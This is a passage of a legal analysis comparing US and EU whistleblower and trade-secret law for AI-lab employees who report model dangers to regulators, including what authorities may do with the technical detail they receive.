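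She would do better to look for another legal duty that the company may have breached. It might have broken a promise in a federal contract or misled its investors. She could also argue that releasing the model is negligent and that negligence is a violation of law, since section 1833(b) is not limited to crimes or breaches of statutes. But negligence claims normally require harm, and none has happened yet. The Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies could help her much more, because carelessness about a serious danger might then breach a statute.

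### The lawsuit as retaliation

A tester without immunity could argue that the company's lawsuit is itself unlawful retaliation. SB 53 gives her a reasonable case because it forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee "for disclosing" protected information, and it doesn't limit retaliation to employment decisions such as dismissal. Under SB 53's burden of proof, the company would then have to show reasons for suing that are independent of her report. A claim that she also gave the file to a competitor would qualify, but a claim over the report itself probably would not.

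The argument is weaker against a federal claim, because a state law cannot cancel a right that Congress created. The company could sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and SB 53 gives way where federal law preempts it. The tester can point to a note in the U.S. Code, under which the amendments that created the federal claim do not "preempt any other provision of law". The note supports letting her bring a retaliation claim alongside the company's lawsuit, but does not give her a defence to that lawsuit.

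The federal bill would avoid the conflict between state and federal law, but its wording is narrower. It prohibits discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment", and a trade-secret lawsuit does not clearly fall under either. Courts are also reluctant to penalise people for bringing sound claims. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that the federal labour board could not halt a well-founded lawsuit even if the employer had sued to retaliate. That case concerned a different statute, but a developer with a real trade secret would cite it. This route is therefore much less dependable against a strong claim than against a weak or vindictive one.

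### Consent, contracts and public policy

An employer's own policy may provide a defence, because under the federal definition disclosing a trade secret is misappropriation only if the owner has not consented. OpenAI's 2024 policy on giving documents to agencies looks much like consent, while the vaguer 2026 wording is less helpful. A covered employee could add that SB 53 forbids the company to maintain a policy against her report, so she had no duty to the company to keep the secret from the Attorney General. The company would answer that the duty comes from trade-secret law, which section 5(c) of SB 53 leaves in place. This argument is plausible but untested.

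Section 1833(b) does not mention breach of contract, which is a separate claim. In Pircio's case, the Ohio court barred the contract claim as far as it concerned protected disclosures, because his employment agreement had incorporated the immunity. Many agreements now describe the immunity because the statute requires notice of it. But an agreement that only repeats the statute's reference to a "suspected violation of law" does not protect someone reporting a danger that breaks no law. For covered employees, SB 53's ban on enforcing restrictive contracts is a much better defence.

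Everyone else has to rely on public policy, under which courts sometimes recognise a privilege to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. Sprankling quotes the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of US law, which says courts are likely to recognise the privilege for information relevant to public health or safety. The Restatement lists crimes separately, so the privilege could cover a danger that breaks no law, which none of the other routes addresses directly.

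It is also hard to predict, because courts decide only after the disclosure, based on the information, the reason for disclosing it and how the person obtained it. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the privilege to a whistleblower who had removed files from a defence contractor to report illegal activity. The former beer worker's public-policy defence also failed, and Seyfarth Shaw reports that the court found the company likely to succeed on both its trade-secret and contract claims. The tester is in a better position because she would go to an agency, especially if she sends only a few relevant pages. *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal* (2021) found that existing protections for whistleblowers, including those in contract law, were neither readily accessible nor certain.

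### Amending the immunity

The immunity's limit to violations of law reflects the problem Congress was trying to solve. In January 2016, law professor Peter Menell proposed a similar immunity in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), citing Enron, WorldCom and Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme as examples of fraud. Later that month, Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley added the immunity to the trade-secrets bill, and their committee accepted it without objection. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act leaves that immunity unchanged.

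Menell argued that confidential disclosure does not threaten legitimate trade secrets, because officials and attorneys already have duties to protect what they receive. Those duties do not depend on whether the conduct is illegal, so his reasoning also applies to dangers that break no law. Companies could object that a violation of law is a clearer test than danger, and that a wider immunity would let an employee hand over valuable methods because of an ordinary disagreement about risk. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) describes even the existing immunity as a serious risk for companies.

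Sprankling proposes immunity for anyone who confidentially discloses an AI-related trade secret to a designated official, provided they have good grounds for thinking that the secret seriously endangers the public's health or safety. The wording also needs to cover secrets that reveal a risk but don't pose one themselves, as a test score might. Congress could instead extend the immunity in section 1833(b) to confidential reports of any danger covered by the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which requires the danger to be substantial and specific. California could grant this immunity only against claims under its own trade-secret law, so a developer could still sue under federal law.

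## Article 87 of the EU AI Act and the directive behind it

Article 87 of the EU AI Act is a single sentence that does not mention trade secrets. It applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to people who report infringements of the Act, so the rules on technical detail are in that directive. The directive covers both retaliation and trade-secret liability, and it expressly mentions trade secrets. US law covers the two issues in separate statutes with different conditions.

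The directive's main condition for protecting a reporter from liability is that she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing a piece of information was necessary to reveal a breach. The tester's score will usually meet that condition, but a page of unrelated code will not.

Suppose now that the tester works in her company's Berlin office under a German contract, and the company is about to sell the model across the EU without effective safeguards against weapons advice.

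### Dates, the Digital Omnibus and national law

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. Until then, employees who broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection, according to a European Commission statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). However, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) notes that some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already qualified for protection because the directive covered those fields.

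The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it did not change Article 87 or its starting date, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the regulation on 16 June, and it came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

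The Omnibus affected what employees can report by postponing most duties on "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as law enforcement and border control, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company cannot infringe these duties until they apply, so an employee who finds that a border-control system falls short of them has little to report under Article 87 for now. Duties on general-purpose AI models, the kind the tester works on, have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were on the market before August 2025.

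A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly, but a directive requires each EU member state to pass its own law, and the tester would rely mainly on the German one in court. All member states had passed such laws by July 2025, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. However, a 2024 Commission report found that several needed improvement, including in the breaches they covered and their measures against retaliation.

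Some national laws implementing the directive may not cover breaches of the AI Act. The directive's annex lists the EU laws whose breaches it covers, and lawmakers have amended the directive when passing some later laws, such as the one on crypto-assets. The consolidated text of December 2024 does not list the AI Act among the amending laws. A national statute that copied the annex as a closed list could therefore omit AI Act infringements, and Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow to add them.

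An employee in such a country could argue that Article 87 applies whatever the national list contains, because it is part of a regulation. She could also argue, as AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) does, that the AI Act is itself a product-safety law and therefore already within the directive. Both arguments are reasonable, but she would have to make them in court against an employer that could point to the wording of the national statute.

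### What counts as a breach and who may receive the report

Article 5 of the directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules. If a company ran its required safety tests only on a version of the model it knew to be harmless, it might comply with the wording of the rules and still commit a breach.

The tester may report reasonable suspicions, attempts at concealment, and breaches that are very likely to happen, so she does not have to wait until the company releases the model. She may also report a breach at another organisation she deals with through her work. An evaluator's employee in Paris could report the developer whose model she was testing, whereas SB 53 protects only the developer's own covered employees.

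The directive covers almost everyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff. In Berlin, the product manager has the same rights as the tester, even though the product manager's position is much weaker than the tester's in California.

Article 6 of the directive protects reporters who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope, and who use one of the permitted channels. An honest mistake does not remove protection. Under the directive's recitals, neither does a selfish motive. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, and they guide interpretation but cannot override the articles. A reporter under the directive therefore avoids the dispute over motive that the word "solely" can cause under the US immunity.

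The recitals also protect people who raise reasonable suspicions without "positive evidence", though not those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours. A tester therefore does not have to disclose any technical detail to qualify, but doing so may help her show that her suspicion had a basis.

She may report inside the company, to a national authority, or to both, in either order or at the same time. Article 6(4) gives the same protection to people who report to EU bodies, including the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Koivula and Koch, writing before the AI Office opened its reporting channel, thought national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection. That may be true where national law is unclear about reports to EU bodies. For this model, though, only the Commission can enforce the relevant duties, so a national authority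 would have to pass the report on.

### Release from confidentiality

Article 21(2) provides that people who report in accordance with the directive "shall not be considered to have breached any restriction on disclosure of information". They also incur no liability "of any kind" for the report if they reasonably believed that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach.

The words "any restriction" cover contracts, company policies and statutory duties of secrecy, with a few exceptions such as classified information. The recitals mention loyalty clauses and nondisclosure agreements, which an employer may not use to prevent a report or penalise the person who made it. According to the recitals, the release covers civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability.

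This settles a question that SB 53 and the federal bill leave open, because the tester would have to show only that the technical detail met the necessity condition.

The same condition limits what a whistleblower may send. According to the recitals, protection should not extend to "superfluous information" that they revealed without reasonable grounds for thinking it necessary. Article 21(4) similarly leaves ordinary law to govern acts that are unrelated to the report or "not necessary for revealing a breach".

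Article 21(2) requires a belief about "such information" rather than about the report as a whole, which suggests that a court should examine each piece of information separately. If the tester attaches an unnecessary page, she should lose protection from liability only for that page.

She should also keep her protection against retaliation, since Article 6 does not mention necessity. The company could still argue that it dismissed her only for disclosing the surplus page. Under Article 21(5), once she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, a court presumes retaliation and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The company's burden is heavier than under SB 53, where the employee must first show that the report contributed to her dismissal. But the company would have a serious argument if it lost a valuable training method through the surplus page.

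### A score against surplus code

Whether a document is necessary depends on the breach it is meant to reveal. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks that come from the models' capabilities. It also requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested each model, with an exception for some openly released ones. The table shows whether the same file might count as necessary in a report about each duty. The entries are estimates because the directive does not define "necessary".

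| Material | Report that the company is releasing a model without mitigating a serious risk | Report that the company falsified its training documentation |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-three score | Necessary | Probably not necessary |
| Description of the test | Necessary, because the score means little without it | Probably not necessary |
| Message showing that managers knew | Probably necessary | Only if it concerns the documentation |
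| Prompts that defeated the safeguards | Arguable; they can usually wait until the authority asks | Not necessary |
| Page on the training method | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Source code | Not necessary | Only the parts that contradict the documentation |
| Model weights | Not necessary | Not necessary |

The training page is almost certainly a trade secret, and in the last column it is also proof of the breach. The directive does not rank secrets by value, so even a very valuable one can qualify if it reveals the breach, and an internal memo that doesn't reveal it may fail even if the memo is worthless. As with the US immunity, a reporter should therefore tie each document to a named duty.

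An employer might argue that the tester needs to disclose almost no documents, because the tester could describe the problem in two sentences and the Commission could then use its powers under the AI Act to demand the test results from the company. On this strict view, the directive would protect the tester for reporting the concern, but for disclosing very little technical detail.

The wording does not support going that far. Article 16(4) limits what authorities may do with trade secrets in reports, which would make little sense if reporters had no good reason to include them. Asking the company works only if it answers honestly, which the tester may have reason to doubt. The test is also what she reasonably believed when she reported, even if a court with the full file later decides otherwise.

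The directive is not entirely consistent about whether a disclosure must have been necessary. Article 21 requires only reasonable grounds for believing that it was, while the recitals on trade secrets refer to necessity without mentioning belief. An employer could cite the recitals to argue for a stricter test where a trade secret is involved, but the argument is weak because an article prevails over a recital and Article 21(7) applies the belief test in a sentence that lists trade-secret claims. Still, a careful whistleblower would leave out any secret whose relevance she could not explain.

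The strict view is more persuasive for the prompts, which are dangerous in themselves. The tester could say in her report that she has the prompts and will supply them on request. If the recipient then asked for them, it would be hard to call them superfluous.

### Copying the file

Under Article 21(3), reporters are not liable for acquiring or accessing the information unless doing so was "a self-standing criminal offence". The recitals apply this protection to people who copy documents they can lawfully access, or take them off the premises, even if their contract says the documents belong to the employer. OpenAI's policy, for example, treats taking documents out of its IT system as misconduct "unless protected by law". In the EU, copying a relevant file for a report to an authority would generally fall within that exception.

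Under the directive's recitals, a whistleblower should not be liable for reading a colleague's emails, opening files she does not normally use at work, or photographing a part of the building she does not usually enter, if doing so raises only a civil, administrative or employment issue. In the US, only a trial court's ruling in the FirstEnergy case offers comparable protection.

The recitals give physical trespass and hacking as examples of crimes that remain punishable. If the tester broke into a server to obtain the score, a prosecutor could charge her with the break-in, but she could still rely on the directive's separate defence for disclosing the score. The recitals preserve that defence even when a whistleblower obtained the information through a crime.

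The directive's effect is less clear in countries that make it a crime to acquire a trade secret. The directive does not define "self-standing", and a prosecutor could argue that such an offence is complete as soon as an employee copies the file, before she reports anything. But trespass and hacking are crimes whatever the intruder finds, whereas this offence depends on the secrecy of the information she reports. If it counted as self-standing, Article 21(3) would offer little protection to people whose evidence is a trade secret. The recitals also extend immunity to people who copy documents they may lawfully open. An employee with permission to read the file should therefore usually be safe, but the position of an employee without permission is uncertain.

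National law can reduce the problem. Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 punishes the unlawful acquisition of a trade secret only if the person acted to promote competition, out of self-interest, for a third party's benefit or with intent to harm the business. A tester who copies a score to warn a regulator would ordinarily have none of these purposes, though a prosecutor might stretch "a third party's benefit" to cover the warning. The act also exempts people who acquire or disclose a secret to uncover unlawful acts or other misconduct, if doing so is suited to protecting the general public interest.

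### Trade-secret claims and waivers

If the company sues the tester in Germany for sending the score and the test description to the AI Office, Article 21(7) lets her seek dismissal, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary. The article covers claims over trade secrets, breach of secrecy, data protection, defamation and copyright. Because it covers copyright, it also protects her if she sends an internal memo that contains no trade secret.

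Article 21(7) also connects the directive to EU trade-secret law. If a report contains trade secrets and meets the directive's conditions, the disclosure counts as lawful under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which permits any disclosure that EU or national law allows. Legally, the tester has therefore not misused the secret, so she does not need a personal excuse for a wrongful act. The federal bill has no equivalent provision.

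According to the recitals, the company should have to prove that the tester did not meet the conditions. Member states must penalise employers that bring "vexatious proceedings" against whistleblowers. The tester may still need a lawyer, but the company risks a penalty if it sues merely to put pressure on her.

Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 follows the same scheme. A whistleblower may disclose a trade secret to a competent reporting office if she has sufficient reason to believe that this is necessary to uncover a violation and she meets the act's ordinary conditions on truth and scope. She can also argue that the information is not a trade secret. Germany's Trade Secrets Act includes a legitimate interest in secrecy in its definition of a trade secret, while the EU Trade Secrets Directive mentions that interest only in its preamble. A company may struggle to show a legitimate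 interest in concealing a violation.

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes, may waive or limit the directive's rights. The ban on limiting rights is useful against a nondisclosure agreement that allows reports to authorities "without confidential attachments". Under such a clause, a tester could still report, but without the evidence that Article 21 allows her to include.

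### Classified information and public disclosure

Article 3(3) of the directive leaves the rules on classified information in place, and the release from liability is subject to that article. The exception covers material that EU or national law protects from unauthorised access for security reasons. A company cannot make a test report classified by marking it "secret". But AI developers sometimes test weapons risks together with governments. If a government agency had supplied classified questions for such a test, the directive would not release the tester from the rules on handling them. She might still be able to report the score if it was not also classified.

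Article 3(3) also preserves legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. If the managers sent their message to ask the company's lawyer for advice about the release, the tester may have to leave it out, even though it shows that the managers knew of the result.

Disclosure to the public has stricter conditions. The recitals count information given to the media, civil society organisations or elected officials as public disclosure, so a file sent on the tester's own initiative to a private evaluator such as METR would probably fall under these rules too. Under Article 15 she has protection in either of two situations:

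- She has already reported to an authority, directly or after an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed. This is usually three months, though an authority may take six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

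These conditions resemble the fourth right-to-warn principle but are more precise because the directive sets a deadline and the recitals require an objective assessment of the response. An authority that investigates and reasonably closes the case has responded appropriately, even if the tester disagrees with its conclusion.

In the weapons example, she might be able to go public immediately, because the recitals mention harm to people's physical integrity as a ground for this. She would still have to show that the disclosure was necessary, which is harder for a newspaper story than for a confidential report. The public can understand the danger from the one-in-three figure without seeing the prompts. The description of the test might be necessary, because outside experts may not believe the figure without it.

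Koivula and Koch note that member states have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently, often restricting it to a last resort. The tester should therefore check German law before speaking to a journalist, even if she clearly meets the conditions in Article 15.

### Dangers that breach no duty

Like the US trade-secret immunity, the directive protects reports of legal breaches, but not reports of danger alone. The difference is that many serious dangers are breaches under the AI Act.

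Article 55 of the Act is the most important provision here. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
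- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duty to mitigate in Article 55 could make the tester's concern a report of a breach. If the company knows that its model gives usable weapons advice and sells it in the EU without effective safeguards, she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Because Article 55, unlike the federal bill, requires the company to respond to the danger, she would also be released from trade-secret liability for reporting it.

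The engineer who found that a supplier's account could download the weights would benefit in the same way. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity under Article 55 as an example of what an employee could safely report. Identifying the account, the server and the missing control would be necessary to reveal that breach.

However, a duty to mitigate risks does not require the company to eliminate them all. The company might add a filter that blocks half of the dangerous answers and say that it has complied. As under the federal bill, the tester would then need scores from tests with the filter switched on. Companies may rely on approved codes of practice to show compliance, so a broken commitment in such a code would also support her suspicion.

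The largest remaining gap concerns models that a company has not released. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. If the company has set a release date, a tester can report a breach that is very likely to happen. If the company plans to use the model only internally, there may be no breach to report. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether risks from purely internal use qualify. Article 55 mentions risks from the "development" of a model, but the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so an employer could argue that the duty does not cover a model it never releases. The gap is serious because developers often use their most capable systems internally before anyone else can.

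Other dangers fall outside Article 55 because the model is too small to count as a systemic risk or the harm is not large enough. In those cases, an employee may find a breach of another EU law, such as one on privacy, product safety or network security.

If there is no breach, the public-interest exception in the Trade Secrets Directive still offers some help. The exception's words "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" would add little if they meant only illegal activity, so a reckless but lawful decision might qualify. The preamble requires the wrongdoing to be "directly relevant", which would again exclude surplus code. It also allows courts to make an exception for someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that her conduct met the criteria. Unlike the Whistleblower Directive, the public-interest exception depends on the employee's purpose and doesn't protect her from dismissal. An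 EU employee who reveals a lawful danger may therefore have a defence to the trade-secret lawsuit but no remedy for losing her job, which is the reverse of the tester's likely position under SB 53.

### The AI Office tool and staff in the United States

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The European Commission invites reports from people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the tool also accepts reports about companies that use systems under the office's direct supervision. Reporters can remain anonymous, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it is competent, and normally gives feedback within three months.

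The tool accepts some reports that the directive does not protect. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information about possible breaches of the Act and about any activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. Someone who reports a danger that breaches no EU law may get a careful answer from the AI Office but have no protection under the directive if their employer identifies them.

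People outside the EU can also use the tool. The AI Act applies to any company that places general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever it is based, so an engineer in San Francisco may have evidence of an infringement. AIWI confirms that an employee in California may report but will not receive EU protection against retaliation.

The directive works through the laws of the member states, which govern employment relationships within their jurisdiction. Article 87 extends the directive to infringements of the AI Act but does not extend German or French employment law to California. An engineer in California could point out that the directive's list of protected people contains no territorial limit, and that the recitals protect citizens of any country. But she would be suing a US employer over a US job, probably in a US court, which would have little reason to apply a European statute.

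According to Koivula and Koch, the directive covers people who work in the EU under a non-EU contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU employment contract. AIWI refers only to people whose contracts fall under EU law. The broader view is more convincing for a Berlin employee whose contract is under California law, since a choice-of-law clause that removed her rights would be hard to reconcile with Article 24 of the directive. The EU's Rome I Regulation on contracts also prevents such a clause from depriving employees of the mandatory protections they would otherwise have, normally those of the country where they usually work. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters have no comparable argument unless they have an EU contract, because the UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive.

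A US employee who sends technical detail to the AI Office may have less protection than one who sends it to an American authority. SB 53 does not list European regulators as recipients, and the federal trade-secret immunity almost certainly does not cover disclosures to officials outside the US. The company could therefore bring a trade-secret claim against her in California, and she could not use Article 21(7) as a defence. AIWI suggests that US employees may qualify for protection under the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if their information shows that the company misled shareholders, but they would need to follow a separate procedure and get legal advice.

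Her main protection is anonymity, and technical detail makes her easier to identify. If she wants both authorities to act, she could send the file to California's Attorney General and give the AI Office only an anonymous description of the concern, naming the documents the office should request from the company.

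## What authorities may do with the technical detail they receive

A law can protect a trade secret by letting employers punish an employee who discloses it, as the exception in section 1102.5 may do. Alternatively, it can let the employee send the secret to an agency and restrict what the agency does with it. The agency can then check the employee's evidence without exposing the secret to the company's rivals, provided the restriction also binds anyone the agency shares the secret with.

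These restrictions matter to developers because a developer could rarely sue the agency itself. The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit "otherwise lawful activity" by federal, state or local government bodies.

### California and "strongly consider"

Suppose California's Attorney General has received the tester's file, containing the score, the description of the test, the managers' message and the training page, and a journalist asks for a copy. The state legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which normally requires state agencies to release records on request. The exemption covers the whole report, so the office does not have to black out the training page and release the rest.

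Exemptions from that Act generally let an agency refuse a request but do not stop it from releasing a record voluntarily. The Legislature justified this exemption on the grounds that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not mention trade secrets.

The exemption would not cover the product manager's report under section 1102.5, because he is not a covered employee. The Attorney General would have to use a more general exemption, such as the one for complaints to the office, which would probably be enough.

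Under section 22757.13(e), the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

An official who forwards the file without checking it for trade secrets breaks this rule, but one who notices the training page, decides that a federal agency needs it to understand the model, and sends it has complied. The rule does not require the official to redact anything, notify the company, give written reasons or obtain a promise of secrecy from the recipient. A court might order an official who failed to consider trade secrets to do so, but would probably not dictate the decision.

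The same Act says that the Attorney General's yearly report "shall not include" information that would compromise trade secrets. The wording on forwarding is less firm, so the Legislature probably meant to leave officials some choice. A complete ban on forwarding trade secrets would have stopped the Attorney General from showing them to the specialists who could interpret them. For the tester's file, an official could send the score, the description and the message, and withhold the training page unless the recipient explained why it was needed.

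The list of risks does not include revealing the employee's identity, although a file that only five people could open may identify her to everyone who receives it. SB 53 allows covered employees to use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Labor Code section that created the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review, but it does not clearly protect callers after that.

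SB 53's public-records exemption also doesn't cover copies held outside the state's executive agencies. California's Legislature has its own open-records law, and federal agencies follow federal law. A copy in a federal agency may be better protected than the state's original, because it can be a crime for federal employees to disclose a trade secret without legal authority.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, the employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. Aggregation may remove more than the trade-secret rule does. The one-in-three figure is probably not a trade secret, but a report that gives only totals would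 omit it because it is a single company's test score. If only two or three employees report in a year, the office might have to say even less to avoid identifying them.

### National authorities in the EU

Article 16(4) of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive is stricter and bars national authorities from using or disclosing trade secrets from a report for purposes "beyond what is necessary for proper follow-up". Follow-up means checking whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach, for example through an investigation or a prosecution.

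A German authority could therefore question the company about the training page, or show the page to a court if it was relevant to the case. It could not give the page to researchers on a government-funded AI project who wanted to copy the method. Article 16(4) limits the purposes of disclosure but does not ban it, so a secret could still become public in a trial unless the court protected it.

The directive also requires authorities' reporting channels to keep information confidential and block access by unauthorised staff. An authority that lacks the power to address a breach must securely pass the report to one that has that power and tell the whistleblower it has done so. Authorities may store reports only for as long as is necessary and proportionate.

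The directive requires member states to penalise anyone who reveals a reporter's identity in breach of its rules. It does not require a penalty for misusing a trade secret, though national law may impose one.

### The AI Office's duties

Article 16(4) applies to "competent authorities", which the directive defines as national authorities, so it does not directly bind the AI Office. Article 6(4) protects employees who report to EU bodies such as the AI Office, but it does not make those bodies follow the directive's rules on handling reports. If the tester in Berlin reports to a German authority, Article 16(4) controls what that authority does with the training page, but if she uploads the page to the AI Office's reporting tool, other rules have to protect it.

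The most important source is Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission, national market authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, including trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. Article 78 is broader than Article 16(4), because a test score can be confidential business information without being a trade secret. It should also bind an outside evaluator that the Commission appoints to test a model. If the Commission hired METR for the case, METR could lawfully see the tester's file, even though the tester might not have been protected if she had sent it to METR herself.

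Article 78 also requires authorities to take effective cybersecurity measures, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete data once they no longer need it. The limit on requests would not require them to reject an unnecessary page that a whistleblower uploaded on her own initiative. The EU's founding treaties also bind EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts.

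The European Commission says that documented internal procedures protect the identities of people who use the AI Office's reporting tool, and Pingen mentions certified encryption and restricted internal access to reports. According to AIWI, which advised on the drafting of the channel's policies, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

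AIWI adds that the office voluntarily adopted the directive's confidentiality standards for national authorities. If these include Article 16(4), the office has also promised to use trade secrets only for follow-up. But the specific commitments that the Commission and AIWI describe concern the reporter's identity, and none mentions trade secrets in uploaded documents. A company worried about its training method would do better to rely on Article 78.

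The consent rule could still protect some technical detail indirectly. Sharing a document that would reveal who sent it also shares identifying information, so the office would need the tester's permission. It could share a general description of the danger more freely.

The company under investigation already knows its own secrets, so showing it the tester's file would not harm its competitive position, but it might reveal who made the report. Companies facing EU enforcement usually have a right to see the evidence against them. The Commission has drafted rules on this for cases about AI systems, which are separate from cases about general-purpose models. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft's safeguards for access to the file but asks for stronger protection for third parties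 who supply information.

The AI Office can reduce this risk by obtaining the same document from the company. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand documentation and run its own evaluations (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). On 24 August, it sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

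Suppose the office asks the company for all its weapons tests. If the company supplies the file, the office can build its case on that copy and keep the tester's copy out of the proceedings. If the company leaves the file out, the tester's copy shows that the answer was incomplete, and an incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine under the AI Act.

Some evidence is harder to obtain this way. Martino Lena argues that safety also depends on decisions such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that companies don't have to disclose these as decisions. The managers' message records such a decision, and the office might not know to ask for the message unless an employee described it.

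### Federal agencies

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set no rules for how authorities handle the material an employee submits, so general federal law would apply. The main statute is the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, which makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information learned through official work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job.

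The statute covers information that officials receive through reports to an agency, so it should apply to reports from whistleblowers. It does not stop officials from using the training page in an investigation. An agency can also disclose a secret if another law, or sometimes a valid regulation, authorises it.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue directly under § 1905, but can use the general law on administrative decisions to challenge an agency's decision to release its information. To use this remedy, the company must hear about the release in time.

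A journalist could request the tester's file from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA's Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information can be confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether that promise is always necessary.

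The training page would almost certainly qualify, and the score probably would too, because developers normally keep such results private before release. The managers' message is less certain to qualify, since a discussion about whether to accept a danger may not be commercial information. While an investigation is open, the agency could often withhold all of this material under another exemption, which covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with proceedings. Otherwise, the agency must usually release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. FOIA is therefore more favourable to the journalist than SB 53, which exempts the whole report.

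Exemption 4 by itself only permits an agency to withhold information. Section 1905 usually requires the agency to withhold it, because courts have read the section as covering at least as much as the exemption does.

The usual warning procedure may not work when the information comes from a whistleblower. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify the "submitter" of confidential commercial information before releasing it, so that the submitter can object. The order defines a submitter as whoever provided the information, so read literally, it would have the agency notify the whistleblower and not the company that owns the secret. An agency could choose to notify the company as well, but that would reveal that someone had reported.

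### Members of Congress

The federal bill protects reports to any member or committee of Congress, but these recipients have the weakest legal duties of secrecy. Section 1905 applies to officers and employees of the United States or its departments and agencies. It probably does not cover members of Congress, because the Constitution treats them separately from officers of the United States. A congressional aide might count as an employee. FOIA does not apply to Congress, so a journalist cannot use it to obtain the file from a senator's office, but it also does not stop the senator from handing the file over.

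The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over their legislative speech. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the Constitution protected him and his aide from being questioned about what they did at the hearing, but not about arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. A senator could likewise read the training page aloud at a hearing without legal liability, but would have weaker protection for posting it online.

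Each chamber can discipline its own members. Under the Senate's rules, a senator who reveals the confidential business of the Senate or its committees can face expulsion. The rule covers the file only if it counts as confidential business, so the tester would do better to agree with a committee on how it will handle the file than to email it to a single member. A written agreement would also help her show that she disclosed the file in confidence, as the federal trade-secret immunity requires.

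### Secure transfer and storage

| Text | Limit on what recipients do with trade secrets | Secure transfer or storage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks before forwarding a report; the yearly report must leave secrets out | No specific rule for employee reports held by the Attorney General |
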